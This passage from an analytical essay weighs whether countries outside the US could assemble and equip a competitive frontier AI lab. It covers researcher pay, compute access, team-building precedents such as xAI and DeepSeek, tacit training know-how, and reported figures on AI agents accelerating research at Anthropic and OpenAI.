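| Tokyo | ¥15m–20m | 95,000–125,000 |
| Seoul | 100m–200m won | 75,000–150,000 |

Anthropic's staff cost nearly $1.3m each, including shares and payroll taxes. American labs also pay far above the local rate in their London offices.

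Averages understate the problem because the best-known researchers earn many times more than their colleagues. A former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard guesses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. In 2025 Meta reportedly promised one researcher in his twenties $250m over four years.

Yet a government or company that could pay for a frontier lab's computers could also afford competitive salaries. Hiring 300 people with frontier experience at $5m a year each would cost $1.5bn a year, about 6 percent of the $27bn or more that Anthropic seems to spend annually on computing for purposes other than serving customers. Japan's Noetra, however, would spend its entire ¥1tn on such a team in about four years, leaving nothing for chips.

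Money may also matter less to the people a new lab would most want to hire. According to jhallard, a surprising number of core researchers at the frontier labs already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and care more about the mission, prestige and interesting problems. They can afford to move to Paris on a whim. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing should eventually let more of its staff do the same by selling their shares.

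### Access to computers

The computing that comes with the job is harder to match than the salary. Anthropic's $27bn for computing works out at about $5m a year per employee, including lawyers and salespeople, or four times what it spends on their pay. A researcher who took the same salary at Mistral or Cohere would have far fewer machines for experiments.

Some eminent people have accepted that trade. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, a Paris-based company that raised about $1bn in March 2026. He also had a scientific reason to leave, because he thinks today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. At Epoch AI's average cost, $1bn buys about 26 MW of IT power. That may be enough to test a new idea, but it would not let AMI Labs compete with the leading labs at building language models.

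Other researchers can work for an American lab without leaving Europe. In late 2024 OpenAI hired three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zürich office and let them open its own office there. Meta hired all three the following June. A European government that wanted them for a domestic lab would have to outbid companies that already pay Californian wages in Switzerland.

### How quickly a team can form

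A new lab can reach the frontier in under two years if it starts with experienced people and a lot of money. Elon Musk announced xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, in July 2023. Its founding team came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. The company built its first Memphis data centre, with 100,000 H100s, in about four months in 2024. Its Grok 3 model led a popular public ranking of chatbots in February 2025, 19 months after the announcement.

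Keeping a team together may be harder. Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026. jhallard also recounts reports that xAI's staff used Claude to write software until Anthropic cut them off.

DeepSeek got close to the frontier with staff trained mostly in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford traced the careers of 201 researchers named on its papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, many of them for only a year. This is encouraging for France, Canada or South Korea, whose universities train people just as well. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia accelerators before American export controls began, so its young researchers could learn by running large experiments.

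Hiring star researchers does not guarantee success. Meta recruited leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind in 2025 at huge expense, but jhallard judges that by early 2026 it had still not regained a place beside the top American labs. He compares a good lab to a sports team, in which the right combination of people matters more than their individual fame.

On this evidence, a lab with 200 to 300 people, some of them veterans of a frontier lab, could become competitive in about two years if it had large computers from the start. London is the easiest place to assemble such a team because DeepMind's staff already live there. Paris and Toronto come next. A lab in Tokyo or Seoul would need to hire more foreigners or take longer.

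### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Veterans matter partly because people learn to run large training jobs mainly by doing it, though a manual helps. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Engineers then have to work out whether a chip, a cable or the software is at fault, and resume from a saved copy. Each hour that 100,000 chips sit idle wastes $150,000 to $400,000.

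The research also depends on judgement. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons nobody understands. He says staff make decisions under time pressure, based on small trial runs whose trends may not continue at full size. He thinks a handful of particular people can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. As a former insider, he has seen this work up close, but he may overrate how unusual his old colleagues are.

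The labs keep secret some knowledge that would be easy to write down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research this autumn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes rivals could learn something useful from a few pages of results.

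Secrets of this kind usually leak within months, as DeepSeek's quick imitation of OpenAI's reasoning model suggests. Practical skill spreads more slowly because it moves with the people who have it. A host country therefore gains more from hiring 20 engineers who have kept a huge training run going than from a stolen document, which it could not lawfully use.

### How much research AI already does

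New labs may soon need fewer of these researchers. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the ratings alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

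OpenAI measures something more concrete, which is how often its coding agents finish a task without help. Its latest report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 18 November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Research work at OpenAI | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
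| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March | 46% in October |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March | 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25%, August to October |

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents, rather than from better models. Still, the high score for monitoring is good news for a new lab, because watching a large run for problems otherwise takes scarce engineers. A lab that wanted to serve millions of customers would get less help.

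The agents have also begun to replace some of the advice from experienced colleagues. An earlier report in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), said agents were very good at fixing faults in the company's research systems. Several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with such faults saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Agents at a new lab could learn that lab's systems, though they would not know OpenAI's.

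Following the leading labs should become easier too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test 15 months later. A small team in Paris could use such models to try published methods far faster than it could by hand, although the leading labs no longer publish their best methods.

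### What people still do

People still choose the problems. According to OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote, and over half of the longer tasks they completed needed at least one human intervention. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Experienced researchers may become more valuable for a while, since one person with good judgement can now direct many agents.

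METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

The public record gives more reason for scepticism. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including those for training image classifiers and small language models, and found no clear acceleration. The labs may be ahead of the public because they have stronger models and keep their best results private. But small public contests need little computing, so if AI labour were enough by itself, faster progress should have appeared there early.

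### From a shortage of people to a shortage of compute

Faster researchers speed up progress less than proportionally, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough estimate that people would have to work about five times faster for overall progress to go twice as fast. It also cites an Anthropic estimate that implies about 40 times. If either figure is roughly right, a lab with brilliant AI agents and few chips would soon run out of useful things for them to do.

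OpenAI expects this too, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That could make researchers in Canada and Britain less of an advantage and a gigawatt of power in Alberta or India more of one, which would be bad for countries whose main strength is people.

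A lab also has to pay for the AI agents its researchers use, though the cost is manageable at present. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 300 researchers working 250 days a year would use $180m worth. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, and the bills are growing quickly.

The bigger risk for a foreign lab is losing access to the best models. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher, asked a hypothetical question, would rather give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, than lose the coding agents. A lab in Toronto or Paris has to rent comparable agents from its American competitors. Anthropic could cut the lab off, as it did xAI, and Washington could order a cutoff for everyone outside the United States, as it did in June.

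Even a foreign lab with uninterrupted access to the leading labs' models would have weaker tools than those labs do. They use unreleased models internally, and a commentator quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that they give their agents about 10,000 times the compute an outsider uses. If this doubles the pace of progress at the frontier, a lab one year behind would trail in ability by as much as a lab two years behind did before.

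A new lab could keep open-weight models on its own machines as a backup, though the best of them are some months behind the frontier. A country that hosts an American lab could connect it to the grid only if it gives domestic researchers access to its newest models, but an American export order would override that condition.
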